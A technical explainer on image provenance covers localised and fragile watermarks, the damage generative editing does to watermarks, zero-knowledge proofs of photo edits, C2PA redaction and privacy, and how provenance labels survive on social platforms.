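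A payload could in principle include a map of the edited areas. The simplest version would divide the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 blocks and use one bit per block to record whether it was edited. That takes 256 bits, so Pixel Seal would have no room left for an identifier. The map would also be coarse. The rectangle around the tree in the flood photograph covers 2.8% of the picture, but it touches 12 blocks, so the map would mark 4.7% of the picture as edited. A grid of 64 by 64 would be more precise but would need 4,096 bits.

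A list of rectangles would take less space. Five bits are enough to identify one of C2PA's two dozen or so actions, and another five can identify one of IPTC's 17 source types. The rectangle's position and size can be stored as four whole percentages of seven bits each, or 28 bits in total. Each edit would then need 38 bits, so 256 bits could hold three edits and a 128-bit identifier, with 14 bits left for error correction. But each editing program would have to read the old list, add its own entry and embed the result again, and the list would be unsigned.

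A localised watermark can show where a picture was edited without storing a map of the edits. The publisher spreads a signal across the whole picture before releasing it, and later edits damage that signal where they change the pixels. The detector then maps the edits by finding where the signal is weak.

*ReliaGuard* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combines such a signal with a 16-bit identifier, expanded to 96 bits for error correction. A neural network computes a set of features at each point in the picture, and the detector measures how closely they align with a secret key. A high value means the signal is intact. A second network turns these values into a map of the edited area. The detector needs neither the original picture nor a stored copy.

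The main difficulty is that many generative editors compress the whole picture into a model's internal format and then rebuild it, which weakens the watermark even in parts nobody asked to change. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a pattern that remains detectable after the rebuild, and train the detector to distinguish a gap in the watermark from general fading.

The tests used pairs of pictures with the same generative edit. One picture in each pair was the editor's complete output, and the other was the marked original with only the generated area pasted in. The tests covered three kinds of picture, four sizes of edit and three shapes, with a threshold that wrongly flagged about 1% of the untouched background. Accuracy was the area where the detected and true edits overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. It was 94.9% for pasted edits and 85.6% for complete outputs. The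 best competing method scored 45 percentage points lower on complete outputs. The detector also read every bit of the identifier correctly. After the pictures were processed further, the overlap fell to 86.5% for pasted edits and 81.0% for complete outputs.

This is precise enough to show that somebody replaced a person or a sign. It is less suitable for tiny repairs, because 1% of the background of a 12-megapixel photograph is about 120,000 pixels, 300 times the size of the 400-pixel dust spot in the previous section. The signal is also fairly strong. ReliaGuard allows an average change of up to about 6 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 1 for Pixel Seal on photographs. (Both are root-mean-square figures, which don't always reflect what people notice.)

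A watermark can be used to map edits, but the map doesn't show what an edit did, who made it or which tool they used. It covers only edits made after the publisher added the watermark.

WAM and similar methods allow the opposite approach, in which an image generator could mark only the objects it creates and a detector would find where the mark is present. Yao and colleagues call these local watermarks. They tested five methods against 55 kinds of change to pictures from four collections, and none withstood every change. When the marked area was replaced or regenerated, nearly all the methods did no better than chance. They conclude that these methods are still too brittle for reliable use.

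### Marks that break when a file changes

To make a simple fragile watermark, a program divides a picture into blocks and computes a hash of each block with a secret key, ignoring the lowest bit of every pixel value. It then writes the hash into those lowest bits, where nobody can see it. If someone alters a block, its hash no longer matches, which shows where the change is.

Ordinary compression changes the lowest bits of nearly the whole picture. After one upload to a site that compresses images, every block would probably fail the watermark check, so the check could not show which one contains the forged detail.

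*VeriOrigin* (2026) uses one watermark for two checks. If a file arrives without lossy compression, the recipient can remove the watermark, recover the original picture bit for bit and confirm that it is intact. After lossy processing, this exact check no longer works, but a detector can still identify the source and locate altered areas. A news agency that sends uncompressed files to its clients could use the exact check, but on social media only the less precise one would normally be available.

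For undamaged files, the exact check provides much the same assurance as a manifest's hard binding. The watermark would also remain if a program dropped the metadata but left the pixels unchanged. However, the recipient needs the right detector, whereas any program that supports C2PA can check a hash.

### When a generator retouches a real photograph

Suppose the newspaper removes the tree from its flood photograph with an AI service that watermarks the whole of every picture it produces. SynthID's embedder works on a finished picture, however that picture was made. If the service used such a watermark, the detector would find a full-strength signal across the flood water, the houses and the mayor, although the model had generated only the small area behind the tree.

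A website that reported this result as "AI-generated" would repeat Meta's 2024 mistake. The newspaper would also find this label harder to correct than a metadata entry, because the watermark is designed to survive compression and cropping. Gowal and colleagues list detecting and handling "fractional watermarks" as future work.

The service could use the payload to distinguish a generated picture from an edited one. This would take a single bit, which many systems have room for, but a checker who looked only at the detection score would miss it. The editing program would also need to pass this information to the embedder.

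Alternatively, the service could paste the generated area into the original photograph and mark only that area. A detector would then find the mark only where the tree used to be. This is the most informative option, but Yao and colleagues found that smaller marked areas made the payload harder to recover. Small retouches are therefore the hardest to mark precisely, and they are also the edits for which a mark on the whole picture is most misleading.

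The photograph may already have a watermark from the newspaper or the camera. In *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks*, Petrov (2025) tested several open-source methods together and found that they could share an image with only minor effects on image quality and decoding. A detector could then find both the newspaper's identifier and the AI service's mark, which would be good evidence that the service had processed an existing picture. The table shows what each kind of mark could contribute in this case.

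| Mark | When somebody adds it | What a check could show after the tree is gone |
|---|---|---|
| System mark | After the edit | The picture passed through this AI service |
| Identifier | Before the edit | Which record describes the original photograph |
| Localised mark | Before the edit | Something changed near the right-hand edge |
| Fragile mark | Before the edit | The file is no longer the original |

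The identifier and the localised mark can do this only if they survive the edit, and they may not.

### Damage from ordinary generative editing

In March 2026, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, explained why an editor can erase a watermark without anyone intending it. Many editors use diffusion, which adds random noise to a picture and then removes it step by step while following the user's instruction. The noisy picture is:

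√a · picture + √(1 − a) · noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a stronger edit uses a smaller value. As a falls, the picture and its watermark fade while the noise grows. The ratio of the watermark's power to the noise's is a · γ² / (1 − a), where γ is the watermark's original strength. If γ is 0.01 and a is 0.5, the noise has 100 times the watermark's amplitude. The model then reconstructs a plausible picture, but it hasn't learned to restore a faint hidden pattern. Because the model may rebuild the whole picture, even a local edit can damage the watermark elsewhere.

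The argument is sound, but Qi and colleagues don't measure the damage. They state that all their tables are illustrative and contain hypothetical values.

In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) edited watermarked pictures with FLUX.1 Kontext, a model that follows written instructions. At a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, detectors found the watermarks in only 16% to 75% of the edited pictures, depending on the method and the kind of picture. Detection was lowest for bedrooms and churches, where the instructions changed the type of scene. It was 61% to 75% for everyday photographs, where the edits changed the style or lighting or added small things such as a butterfly. With an older editor, DiffusionCLIP, at least 95% of the watermarks survived.

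Better extractors are unlikely to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues retrained two of them on up to 3,200 edited bedroom pictures, and detection stayed between 15% and 23%. Their explanation is that the information is gone. If an edit leaves I bits of information about a message of B random bits, the chance of misreading the message is at least:

1 − (I + 1) / B

If 40 bits of information about a watermark's 100-bit message remain after an edit, no extractor can read the whole message correctly more than 41% of the time.

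They therefore retrained the editor, with an extra penalty for damaging the mark. The retrained parts run only in the last 6 of 28 steps, when the layout of the picture is already fixed. Detection rose to between 97.8% and 100%, and the pictures stayed close to the original editor's results. The retrained editor also preserved random messages it had not seen in training, so it wasn't stamping the same message on everything. For this solution to work, the makers of editing programs would have to retrain their models to protect other companies' marks.

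Marks in an image generator's starting noise are much more durable. A diffusion generator begins with random noise, and some methods shape this noise so that the finished picture carries a recognisable pattern. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, tested eight of these methods with five editors, using 100 captions and five kinds of edit. Immediately after editing, seven of the methods were still detectable in 98.6% to 100% of pictures. The eighth, Tree-Ring, was detectable in 63% to 80%, and in 6% after five edits in a row. Most of these methods work only on generated pictures, so they could show that an edited picture was originally synthetic but would rarely help a news photographer.

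A robust identifier can mislead after a major edit. If an editor turns a parish church into a Gothic cathedral and preserves the mark, the identifier still leads to the record of the parish church. A viewer would need the thumbnail in that record to see that the picture had changed. A localised mark that the edit has partly destroyed is more useful for detecting the change than an identifier that has survived intact.

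### Why text supports less detail

A picture has millions of pixel values that a program can shift slightly without anyone noticing. Readers can see every character of a text, so a language model can hide a signal only in its choices between words that fit about equally well. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) that images, audio and video are easier to mark because they have higher entropy, meaning the generator has more freedom in what it produces. Text has lower entropy, and code usually has even less.

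A text watermark detector looks for a statistical pattern across many words and estimates how likely that pattern would be without a watermark. A long generated article can provide strong evidence, but a single sentence contains few word choices. If a model only corrects the spelling in a reporter's story, it makes hardly any choices, so there is almost nowhere to put a watermark. A program could watermark the reporter's own sentences by replacing words with synonyms, but this might change their meaning.

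Longer messages are difficult too. Some methods read a hidden message by trying every possible one and choosing the best match, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 32-bit message, the shortest used by any of the image methods Yao and colleagues compared, would require about 4.3 billion attempts.

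## Can an edit history be proved without trusting the editor?

A watermark has room for only an identifier or a rough map of changes, so a detailed edit history has to come from a manifest, which declares the history without proving it. For the flood photograph, Example Software signed a list with a crop, a tone adjustment and a generative repair. A reader has to trust that the program recorded every edit and kept its signing key safe. Datta, Chen and Boneh point out in *VerITAS* that open-source editors typically cannot protect a key at all.

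### Publishing the signed original

The simplest solution is to publish the camera's signed original beside the edited picture. The reader's software checks the camera's signature, applies the listed crop and tone adjustment to the original, and compares the result with the published version. If the two match everywhere outside the repaired rectangle, the list is correct and the reader doesn't have to trust the editing program. Software may not be able to reproduce a generative edit, but anyone can compare the two pictures and see what changed, such as a tree that is missing from the published version.

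An exact replay requires the same algorithms that the editing program used, including the way they round numbers. If those are unavailable, software can look for visible differences instead. *SImProv* (2022) describes a system that matches a picture to a database of trusted originals and marks the regions that differ. It uses a neural network trained to distinguish harmless changes from editorial ones, so its result is an estimate and not a proof.

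Sometimes there is no signed original to publish, because the camera did not sign the photo or the photographer deleted the file. In other cases, publishing the original would be dangerous because it would reveal a protester's face that the picture desk had blurred or a house number it had cropped out. Photographers who sell their work also have a commercial reason to keep originals private. A newspaper could show the original only to an outside auditor, but readers would then have to trust the auditor, and a court could order the newspaper or the auditor to hand over the file.

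### Signatures that survive a crop

Proving that a picture was only cropped doesn't require advanced cryptography. A camera can divide the picture into blocks, compute a hash of each block together with some random data, and sign the list of hashes. After a crop, the publisher releases the remaining blocks with their random data, but only the hashes of the missing ones. The reader's software rebuilds the list and checks the camera's signature without seeing what the publisher removed. Without the random data, someone could guess that a missing block showed plain sky and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

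*JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) develops signatures for cropped JPEG files and concludes that zero-knowledge proofs allow many more kinds of edit but are inefficient in size and checking time. The restriction to cropping matters a lot in practice because resizing and blurring mix the values of neighbouring pixels, so no original block remains intact. The camera can't sign a smaller version in advance either, because the size a publisher will want isn't known yet. The New York Times, for example, resizes photographs to 2,048 by 1,365 pixels, according to Datta and colleagues.

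### What a zero-knowledge proof states

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, someone could prove that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth. For a photograph, the secret is the camera's original. Datta and colleagues write the statement as a relation between public and secret values:

R = { (vk, f, x) ; (w, σ) : f(w) = x and Verify(vk, w, σ) = 1 }

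The values before the semicolon are public: the camera's verification key vk, the edit f and the published picture x. The original w and the camera's signature σ are secret. The relation holds if applying the edit to the original gives exactly the published picture and the signature on the original is valid. A newspaper that publishes a proof of this relation shows that it knows such an original and such a signature.

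The edit f is public, so the proof also provides an edit history with exact settings. This history is stronger evidence than a manifest's allActionsIncluded field, which is only the signer's claim that the list of edits is complete. If the newspaper had made one further change, f(w) would no longer equal x and an honest checker would reject the proof. The reader's browser must also decide whether f is acceptable. Datta and colleagues suggest a list of permitted edits based on the Associated Press's rules for news photographs.

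### A crop, step by step

Suppose a greyscale original has only four pixels, with brightness values w = (90, 120, 200, 35), and the picture desk crops it to the middle two, x = (120, 200). *HyperVerITAS*, a 2026 system, expresses the crop as a multiplication by a table of zeros and ones, L, in which each row selects one pixel to keep:

L = [ 0 1 0 0 ; 0 0 1 0 ], and L · w = (120, 200) = x

Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, prove the equation as follows:

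1. The desk's software publishes a commitment to w. This is a short code that fixes the pixel values without revealing them, like a sealed envelope.
2. The software derives random multipliers by hashing what it has published so far, so the desk can't choose them. Say they are r = (3, 5).
3. The checker multiplies the published pixels by r and adds the results: 3 · 120 + 5 · 200 = 1,360.
4. The checker also computes r · L = (0, 3, 5, 0). These are the weights that the original's pixels should have in the same sum.
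5. The software proves that the committed pixels with those weights also add up to 1,360, without revealing any of them.

If the desk had secretly brightened the first published pixel from 120 to 130, the checker would get 1,390 in the third step and the sums would not match. The change would go undetected only if the random multipliers happened to cancel the error, which practically never happens in real systems because they draw the multipliers from a vast range. Checking one sum can therefore replace comparing millions of pixels.

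The software still has to prove that the committed pixels are the ones the camera signed. This step takes the most computation, because the camera signs a hash and the proof has to cover hashing the whole original. Datta and colleagues consider a proof for SHA-256, the usual hash, practically infeasible for a 30-megapixel photograph, which has about 90 megabytes of pixel data. They instead use a hash that is mostly multiplication and addition, which is much easier to prove. It multiplies the pixels by a random table with 128 rows and shortens the result to 32 bytes. This hash is secure only when the input values are small, so the software must also prove that every value lies between 0 and 255.

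Cameras would therefore have to sign something different from what they sign today. The new hash takes about 4.2 seconds for a 30-megapixel picture on the researchers' test machine, compared with 1.7 seconds for SHA-256. The system also relies on a signature on raw pixel values, while the hard binding in a C2PA manifest covers the bytes of the finished file. Cameras already on sale would need at least a software update.

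### From 128 pixels to 33 megapixels

Naveh and Tromer built the first system of this kind, PhotoProof, in 2016. According to Datta and colleagues, it took a few minutes to prove an edit to a 128 by 128 pixel picture. *ZK-IMG* (2022) reached 720p, about 0.9 megapixels, but needed a very large server. According to the preprint of *VIMz*, a later system, ZK-IMG took 9 minutes and 139 gigabytes of memory to prove a crop, and 22 minutes and 305 gigabytes to prove a blur or similar filter. Checking a proof took less than 10 milliseconds.

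VerITAS, presented at a security conference in 2025, was the first system to handle photographs of about 30 megapixels. Of its two versions for cameras, the basic one takes 24 minutes to prove the signed hash and more than three minutes to check the proof, which is too slow for someone reading the news. The optimised version takes an hour to prove and 0.2 seconds to check. Proving the edit itself adds a few minutes, and checking that proof in a browser takes about two seconds. Datta and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.42 per photograph on a rented server, plus up to nine cents per edit. The largest hash proofs needed 57 to 72 gigabytes of memory, more than an ordinary laptop has.

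Later systems mostly try to use less memory. *VIMz* (Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, 2025) processes the picture in steps and folds the proof of each step into the next, so the computer needs only enough memory for one step. Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues (2024) divide the picture into tiles and prove each tile separately. HyperVerITAS keeps VerITAS's general design but replaces its most memory-intensive mathematics. Greiner and colleagues tested all four systems on one laptop with 36 gigabytes of memory. The table shows their results for cropping away half of a 33-megapixel picture.

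| System | Time to prove | Peak memory | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS, fastest version | 6.7 minutes | 27 GB | 63 seconds | 363 MB |
| Tiles (Della Monica and colleagues) | 30 minutes | 3 GB | 5 minutes | 0.13 MB |
| VIMz | 112 minutes | 9 GB | 0.5 seconds | 0.01 MB |
| VerITAS | Ran out of memory above 4 megapixels | | | |

HyperVERITAS is by far the fastest at proving, but its proof is more than three times as large as the uncompressed photograph, which is too large for a website to send to a phone. Another version has proofs of only about 55 kilobytes, but on the same laptop it stopped at 8 megapixels and its proof took 50 seconds to check. A newspaper proves each picture once and thousands of readers check it, so VIMz suits publication better, even though its two-hour proving time is too long for breaking news.

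VIMz can also prove a series of edits without revealing the versions in between. Each proof includes hashes of the picture before and after one edit, and the checker confirms that each "after" hash matches the next "before" hash. In HyperVerITAS, a crop followed by a greyscale conversion is still a single multiplication and addition, so one proof can cover both.

### Compression, video and two security flaws

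Most of these systems leave out the last step before publication, which is JPEG compression. If a website compresses the picture after the newspaper has made the proof, the pixels change and the proof no longer matches. *Verifiable Compression of Images* (Zhang, Zhou and Bünz, 2026) presents SPEG, which includes JPEG compression in the proof. For a 1080p picture, about 2 megapixels, SPEG takes 47 seconds on a personal device, or 2 seconds if the camera signs a special commitment instead of an ordinary hash. VerITAS took 227 seconds on the same hardware for a simple resize. SPEG's fast mode probably suits AI companies better than cameras at present, because the commitments that Datta and colleagues tested needed 15 to 19 gigabytes of memory for a 30-megapixel picture. *zk-Cinema* (Frolov, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also from August, describes a system that proves edits to signed video.

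A sound mathematical method can still have a faulty implementation or reveal too much. Zhang and colleagues found a gap in VIMz that lets someone forge a proof for an unauthorised picture, and they provide a fix. Greiner and colleagues found a privacy problem in VerITAS's greyscale proof. The standard formula is:

grey = round( 0.30 · red + 0.59 · green + 0.11 · blue )

When converted to greyscale, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 150 and 203 comes to 140.83, which rounds to 141. VerITAS publishes the rounding error to make the proof simpler, but this reveals the exact figure and rules out roughly 99% of the colours that round to 141. Greiner and colleagues warn that an attacker who has the errors for every pixel may be able to reconstruct the colour original closely. HyperVerITAS keeps the errors secret and proves only that they are small.

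Commercial products have not caught up with this research. Succinct, which makes zero-knowledge software, offers ZCAM, a toolkit for camera apps. According to its documentation, both the signature and the proof fail once someone edits the photograph, and proofs for chains of edits are future work.

### Edits and scenes that proofs do not cover

To prove an edit, an engineer has to express it as arithmetic that exactly matches the editing program's result. This is straightforward for crops, greyscale conversion, blurring and standard resizing. Datta and colleagues argue that brightness, contrast, tinting and local lightening or darkening are also provable. A healing brush would be harder, because the proof would require a record of every stroke and the exact algorithm, which the program's maker may not publish.

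Generative edits are even harder to prove. A checker has to know f, but many companies keep their models secret. A company could publish a commitment to its model and prove that this model produced the output, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. Converting a 33-megapixel photograph to greyscale takes about 100 million multiplications. A model with a billion parameters needs at least ten times as many for a single step, usually far more, and a diffusion model may take dozens of steps. *ZK-WAGON* (2025) describes a way to prove that a particular model generated a whole picture, using a checking program made for that model's architecture. It hides the proof in the lowest bits of the pixels, where ordinary JPEG compression would destroy it.

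A newspaper could still prove where a generative edit stopped. HyperVerITAS uses this formula for painting over part of a picture:

x = L · w + E

Here L keeps every pixel outside the chosen area and sets those inside to zero, and E supplies the new colours. Greiner and colleagues use a single colour for E, but the formula would also work with pixels from a generative model. For the flood photograph, the proof would show that the 97.2% of the picture outside the rectangle came unchanged from the camera, however the model filled the rest. Readers could then check the manifest's region of interest instead of trusting it. This works only if the editing program pastes the generated patch into the original instead of rebuilding the whole picture.

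A picture can mislead even when it comes with a valid proof that the edit was permitted. Datta and colleagues give the example of someone who crops Alice out of a photograph and claims that Bob was alone. The crop is genuine, and a news agency's list of permitted edits would allow it. A reader would learn from f that the original was larger, but not what the missing part showed.

Proving an edit history does not show that the scene was real. A newspaper could prove every edit to a signed photograph of an image on a laptop screen. Datta and colleagues suggest checking whether the recorded focal length suits the scene, since a photograph of a screen would probably have a different one, but they expect forgers to adapt. Staged scenes would pass that check. The proof also depends on the security of the camera and its signing key.

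### What a detailed record can reveal

An edit history helps a reader check a photograph, but it may also help someone find the photographer. A camera's manifest can include the place and time of capture, and its certificate may identify the individual camera. Thumbnails show what an edit changed, so they can also reveal what was cropped out for safety. If the desk crops a bystander out of the flood photograph, the camera's thumbnail in the earlier manifest still shows them. Recorded prompts can also identify people, as in "remove my daughter Anna from the school gate".

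Provenance records from many files can together reveal more than the record from any one file. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines seven scenarios in which governments or others misuse provenance data. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with people who document abuses on video, published it with a warning that the technology could enable identity disclosure, behavioural profiling and surveillance.

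Some methods can show that a signature is genuine without revealing the signer. With a group signature, a checker can confirm that one of many cameras signed the picture but not which one. VerITAS could also make the camera's key a secret input to its proof, and VIMz already hides the original signer and the editors. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer who documents abuses by a hostile government and wants to disclose only an affiliation with a news agency. The agency also prefers not to be able to identify the photographer, because a court could force it to reveal the name. A pseudonym would not be enough if the agency kept a list of real names.

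### What a later signer can remove

C2PA lets a program redact sensitive assertions from earlier manifests when it adds a new one. The program deletes the assertion but leaves its hash in the earlier signed claim, so the earlier signature stays valid. The new claim lists the address of each deleted assertion in a field called redacted_assertions. This shows readers that something is missing, and they can usually tell from the address what kind of information it was.

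| Entry in an earlier manifest | Can a later signer remove it? |
|---|---|
| Location, camera details | Yes, if they are in their own assertion |
| Thumbnail | Yes |
| Prompt in its own assertion | Yes |
| List of actions, with its descriptions, times and regions | No |
| Claim and signature, including the signer's certificate | No, because the manifest would no longer be valid |

C2PA protects the list of actions from deletion because the list is the core of the edit history. A newspaper therefore can't hide a generative edit by deleting its entry and keeping the rest of the record. But if a toolmaker copies a prompt into an action's free-text description, the prompt becomes permanent too, so sensitive text should go in a separate assertion. The signing certificate is also permanent, so a photographer at risk needs to decide how to sign before taking the picture.

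A removed entry may still be recoverable. If it had few possible values, such as the name of one of 300 towns, someone could hash each one and compare the results with the hash left in the claim, unless the assertion included random data. An older copy of the manifest that still has the deleted details may also survive in an online repository, and a watermark or fingerprint could lead a reader to it. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* includes advice on repositories for this reason.

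C2PA's implementation guidance also suggests encrypting an assertion instead of deleting it, so that only people with the key can read it. A newspaper could then give a fact-checker the location without publishing it. Anyone else who obtained the key, or forced the newspaper to hand it over, could also read the location.

### Proving one fact about a removed location

Removing a photograph's location also removes evidence of where it was taken. A newspaper may want to show that a photograph comes from a particular region without revealing the street. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) proposes replacing the location with a proof that it lies within a certain distance of a public point. The newspaper's software reads the coordinates from the camera's manifest, creates the proof, removes the coordinates in the usual way, and adds the proof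 to a new manifest.

On a laptop, creating a proof took 0.64 seconds and checking it took 0.22 seconds. Each proof was 768 bytes. To keep the proof small, the researchers approximate the distance formula. In 99% of tests, the error was at most 36 metres at city scale and 1.1 kilometres at country scale, which is accurate enough to show that a picture came from the right region.

However, the formula requires only that a committed location lie within the radius, not that it be the location behind the hash in the camera's claim. Awan and Collomosse write that the hash provides the link, but a dishonest newspaper could commit to a different location unless the proof also covered the hash. Covering it would make the proof slower, since hashing is also the slow part of the image proofs.

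Awan and Collomosse also warn that repeated questions can reveal a hidden location. Suppose a service will prove or refuse any distance claim about the location, and an attacker knows only that it lies within 1,500 kilometres of a city, an area of about 7 million square kilometres. If each answer halved the remaining area, 23 answers would narrow it to less than one square kilometre. A newspaper can avoid this by publishing one fixed proof with the photograph.

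### What human rights groups have asked for

While C2PA was drafting its first specification, WITNESS (2021) asked for a system that was opt-in, did not depend on identity, and gave users control over their privacy. It also wanted to prevent provenance records from becoming a legal or practical requirement for being trusted or visible online. C2PA adopted some of this in its guiding principles, which WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* reproduces. Under these principles, creators, editors and publishers must be able to remove sensitive information, later participants must be able to learn of the removal, and the specification must not require anyone's identity. WITNESS (2022) credited version 1.0 with allowing redaction and anonymous or pseudonymous signing.

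An opinion article in The Hill argues that a person documenting human rights abuses in Ukraine should not have to publish their name and exact location, and must be able to blur faces. Other creators want their names attached to their work. The World Privacy Forum notes this disagreement and points out that the specification allows only some sensitive metadata to be redacted. Making identity optional serves both groups, but only if editing programs make it as easy to stay anonymous as to add a name.

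WITNESS's request that use be voluntary has been less successful. Adobe's users can't turn off the automatic record for generative edits, and laws in the EU and California now require marks on much AI output. The marks don't have to name the user, but California's law requires a unique identifier, and a company that logged identifiers with user accounts could trace a picture to a customer. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025) calls for thorough harm assessments and a formal role for civil society in developing standards. The specification alone can't settle these questions, because software companies decide what their programs record by default and how long they keep their logs.

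## How much of the record survives ordinary sharing?

An edit history helps people only if it is still with the picture when they receive it. The flood photograph can lose its manifest without anyone deliberately removing it, because the manifest is a block of data beside the picture and a lot of everyday software keeps only the picture.

### What everyday handling does to a file

When a reader posts the photograph on a social network, the site's software normally decodes the JPEG, shrinks it, compresses it again and writes a new file. The new file has no manifest unless a programmer made the software copy it across. Even then, the hard binding no longer matches because the picture data has changed. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that any re-encoding or change of format breaks the hard binding,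 even if nobody can see a difference.

A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't include the original's manifest. Messaging apps that compress photographs also remove the manifest, as social networks do, but sending the picture as a document usually delivers the original file unchanged.

Small differences in how people save a file can matter as much as the platform. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The download button kept the content credential, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without one. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, lost the metadata by saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere. Ordinary websites lose simpler information too. *Drupal Image Attribution and Content Credentials* (van Loon and Jason, 2026) reports that a photograph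 on a Dutch heritage site may appear with its creator's name but lose that name when downloaded.

### What platforms kept and displayed

The most recent test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), took place on 21 September 2026. The researchers used ten popular generators to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, 15 of which carried a machine-readable sign of AI. They posted all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X, and also posted the eight videos on YouTube. After 24 hours, 36 of the 59 uploads had an AI label.

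They then downloaded the posts, where the platforms allowed it, and checked them again. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. For Google, that signal is the SynthID watermark. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, as metadata and as a content credential. A picture uploaded to TikTok with a detailed manifest could therefore be downloaded with a signed record of little more than TikTok's label.

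Earlier tests had worse results. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that all eight platforms had removed the content credential from a Sora video. Only YouTube displayed any notice, in a description that viewers had to open. That October, Indicator published 516 AI posts on five platforms and found labels on 169 (33%), according to its *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a repeat of the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

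| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram's improvement is too large to be chance, but the two tests used different generators. A single file changes YouTube's September figure by more than 12 percentage points.

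Many failures happened because a platform looked for the wrong kind of record. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains the March results. Meta's generator wrote the source type into ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA manifest. LinkedIn apparently read only manifests and Instagram only the photo metadata. Pinterest read both but missed Google's manifests, which followed a different version of the specification from OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that generators write the source type in both places.

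The September results suggest this problem persists. All seven uploads from Google's Gemini received a label. TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's two files, although both had a valid content credential and TikTok lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods.

Labels are rarer on posts the researchers did not make themselves. In a sample of posts found with search terms such as "war" and "police", Rijsbosch and colleagues identified 43 deepfakes, 14 of which had a platform label. Some uploaders may have removed the signals on purpose, and others may have used generators that never wrote any.

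A model had made every file uploaded in these tests from scratch, so the tests measured whether an AI flag survives. The manifest of a photograph with three edits holds more information that can be lost. A platform that reads the source type, displays "AI info" and drops the manifest has kept its promise to label AI content, but its users can no longer see the record of the crop, the tone adjustment or the rectangle around the tree.

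### How many generators attach a mark

In the best-known count, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (March 2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 image generators, including chatbots, phone apps and models on the Hugging Face platform. They made at least two images with each one, then searched the files, documentation and any public code for machine-readable marks. They found marks in 19 systems (38%), five of which marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata, eight used an invisible watermark, and one of these used both.

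Later papers sometimes pair this figure with the claim that 18% of generators integrate with C2PA-style labelling. Nemecek and colleagues cite the 18% that way, but it is the share of systems (nine of 50) that put a visible mark on their images. Only five of the 50 (10%) used C2PA.

Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models in their own products attached a machine-readable mark, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. An app built on another company's model did not automatically inherit that model's watermark.

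Nobody appears to have repeated the count with the same 50 systems. In the September 2026 test, nine of the ten generators wrote a machine-readable signal, and six wrote a content credential that the public C2PA checking page could read. But those tools were all widely used, so the result is more comparable to the eight-in-ten figure for large companies in 2025 than to the 38%. The test did not include small apps, which the EU's marking duty also covers.

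### Getting a lost manifest back

If a watermark's payload is an identifier, it can lead to a stored copy of the manifest. For the flood photograph, recovery would work like this:

1. Before publication, the newspaper's software creates an identifier and hides it in the picture as a watermark.
2. The software computes the hard binding, signs the manifest and saves a copy in an online manifest store under the same identifier.
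3. A social network recompresses the picture and drops the embedded manifest.
4. A reader's software runs the watermark decoder on the downloaded copy and obtains the identifier.
5. The software sends the identifier to the store, which returns the manifest with its list of edits, its regions and the camera's original record.
6. The software checks the signature, then compares the downloaded picture with the hard binding.

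Nemecek and colleagues put a Pixel Seal watermark in 500 generated pictures and made three altered copies of each: one compressed, one cropped by 10%, and one put through a simulated screenshot. Their detector recognised the mark in all 1,500 copies. However, the test only checked for a known mark, which is easier than reading an unknown identifier.

The reader also needs the right decoder. New laws in California and the EU require AI generator companies to make their output detectable, yet seven of 13 large providers had no dedicated public detector in August 2026 (Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Only one of the available tools recognised every test image from its own company. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that even where detectors exist, social media platforms are not guaranteed to build in one for every company's mark.

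### Recovery by fingerprint

A fingerprint can replace the watermark in these steps. The software computes a code from the downloaded picture and searches the store for a similar code, so it may find the wrong picture.

Suppose each fingerprint has 64 bits, and the software accepts a match if no more than 10 bits differ, to allow for compression. If the codes of unrelated pictures behaved like coin flips, the chance of an accidental match with any one stored picture would be:

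P = [ C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, 10) ] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1 × 10⁻⁸

C(64, k) is the number of ways in which exactly k of the 64 bits can differ. With a one in 100 million chance of a false match per comparison, each search of a store with 10 billion pictures would return about 100 false candidates. For a 256-bit watermark, the risk of a false match was about 1 in 400,000 for the whole search. Longer fingerprints or a stricter limit would reduce false matches, though a stricter limit would also miss more genuine copies. Real photographs are harder to tell apart than random bits, since two reporters standing side by side may take almost the same picture.

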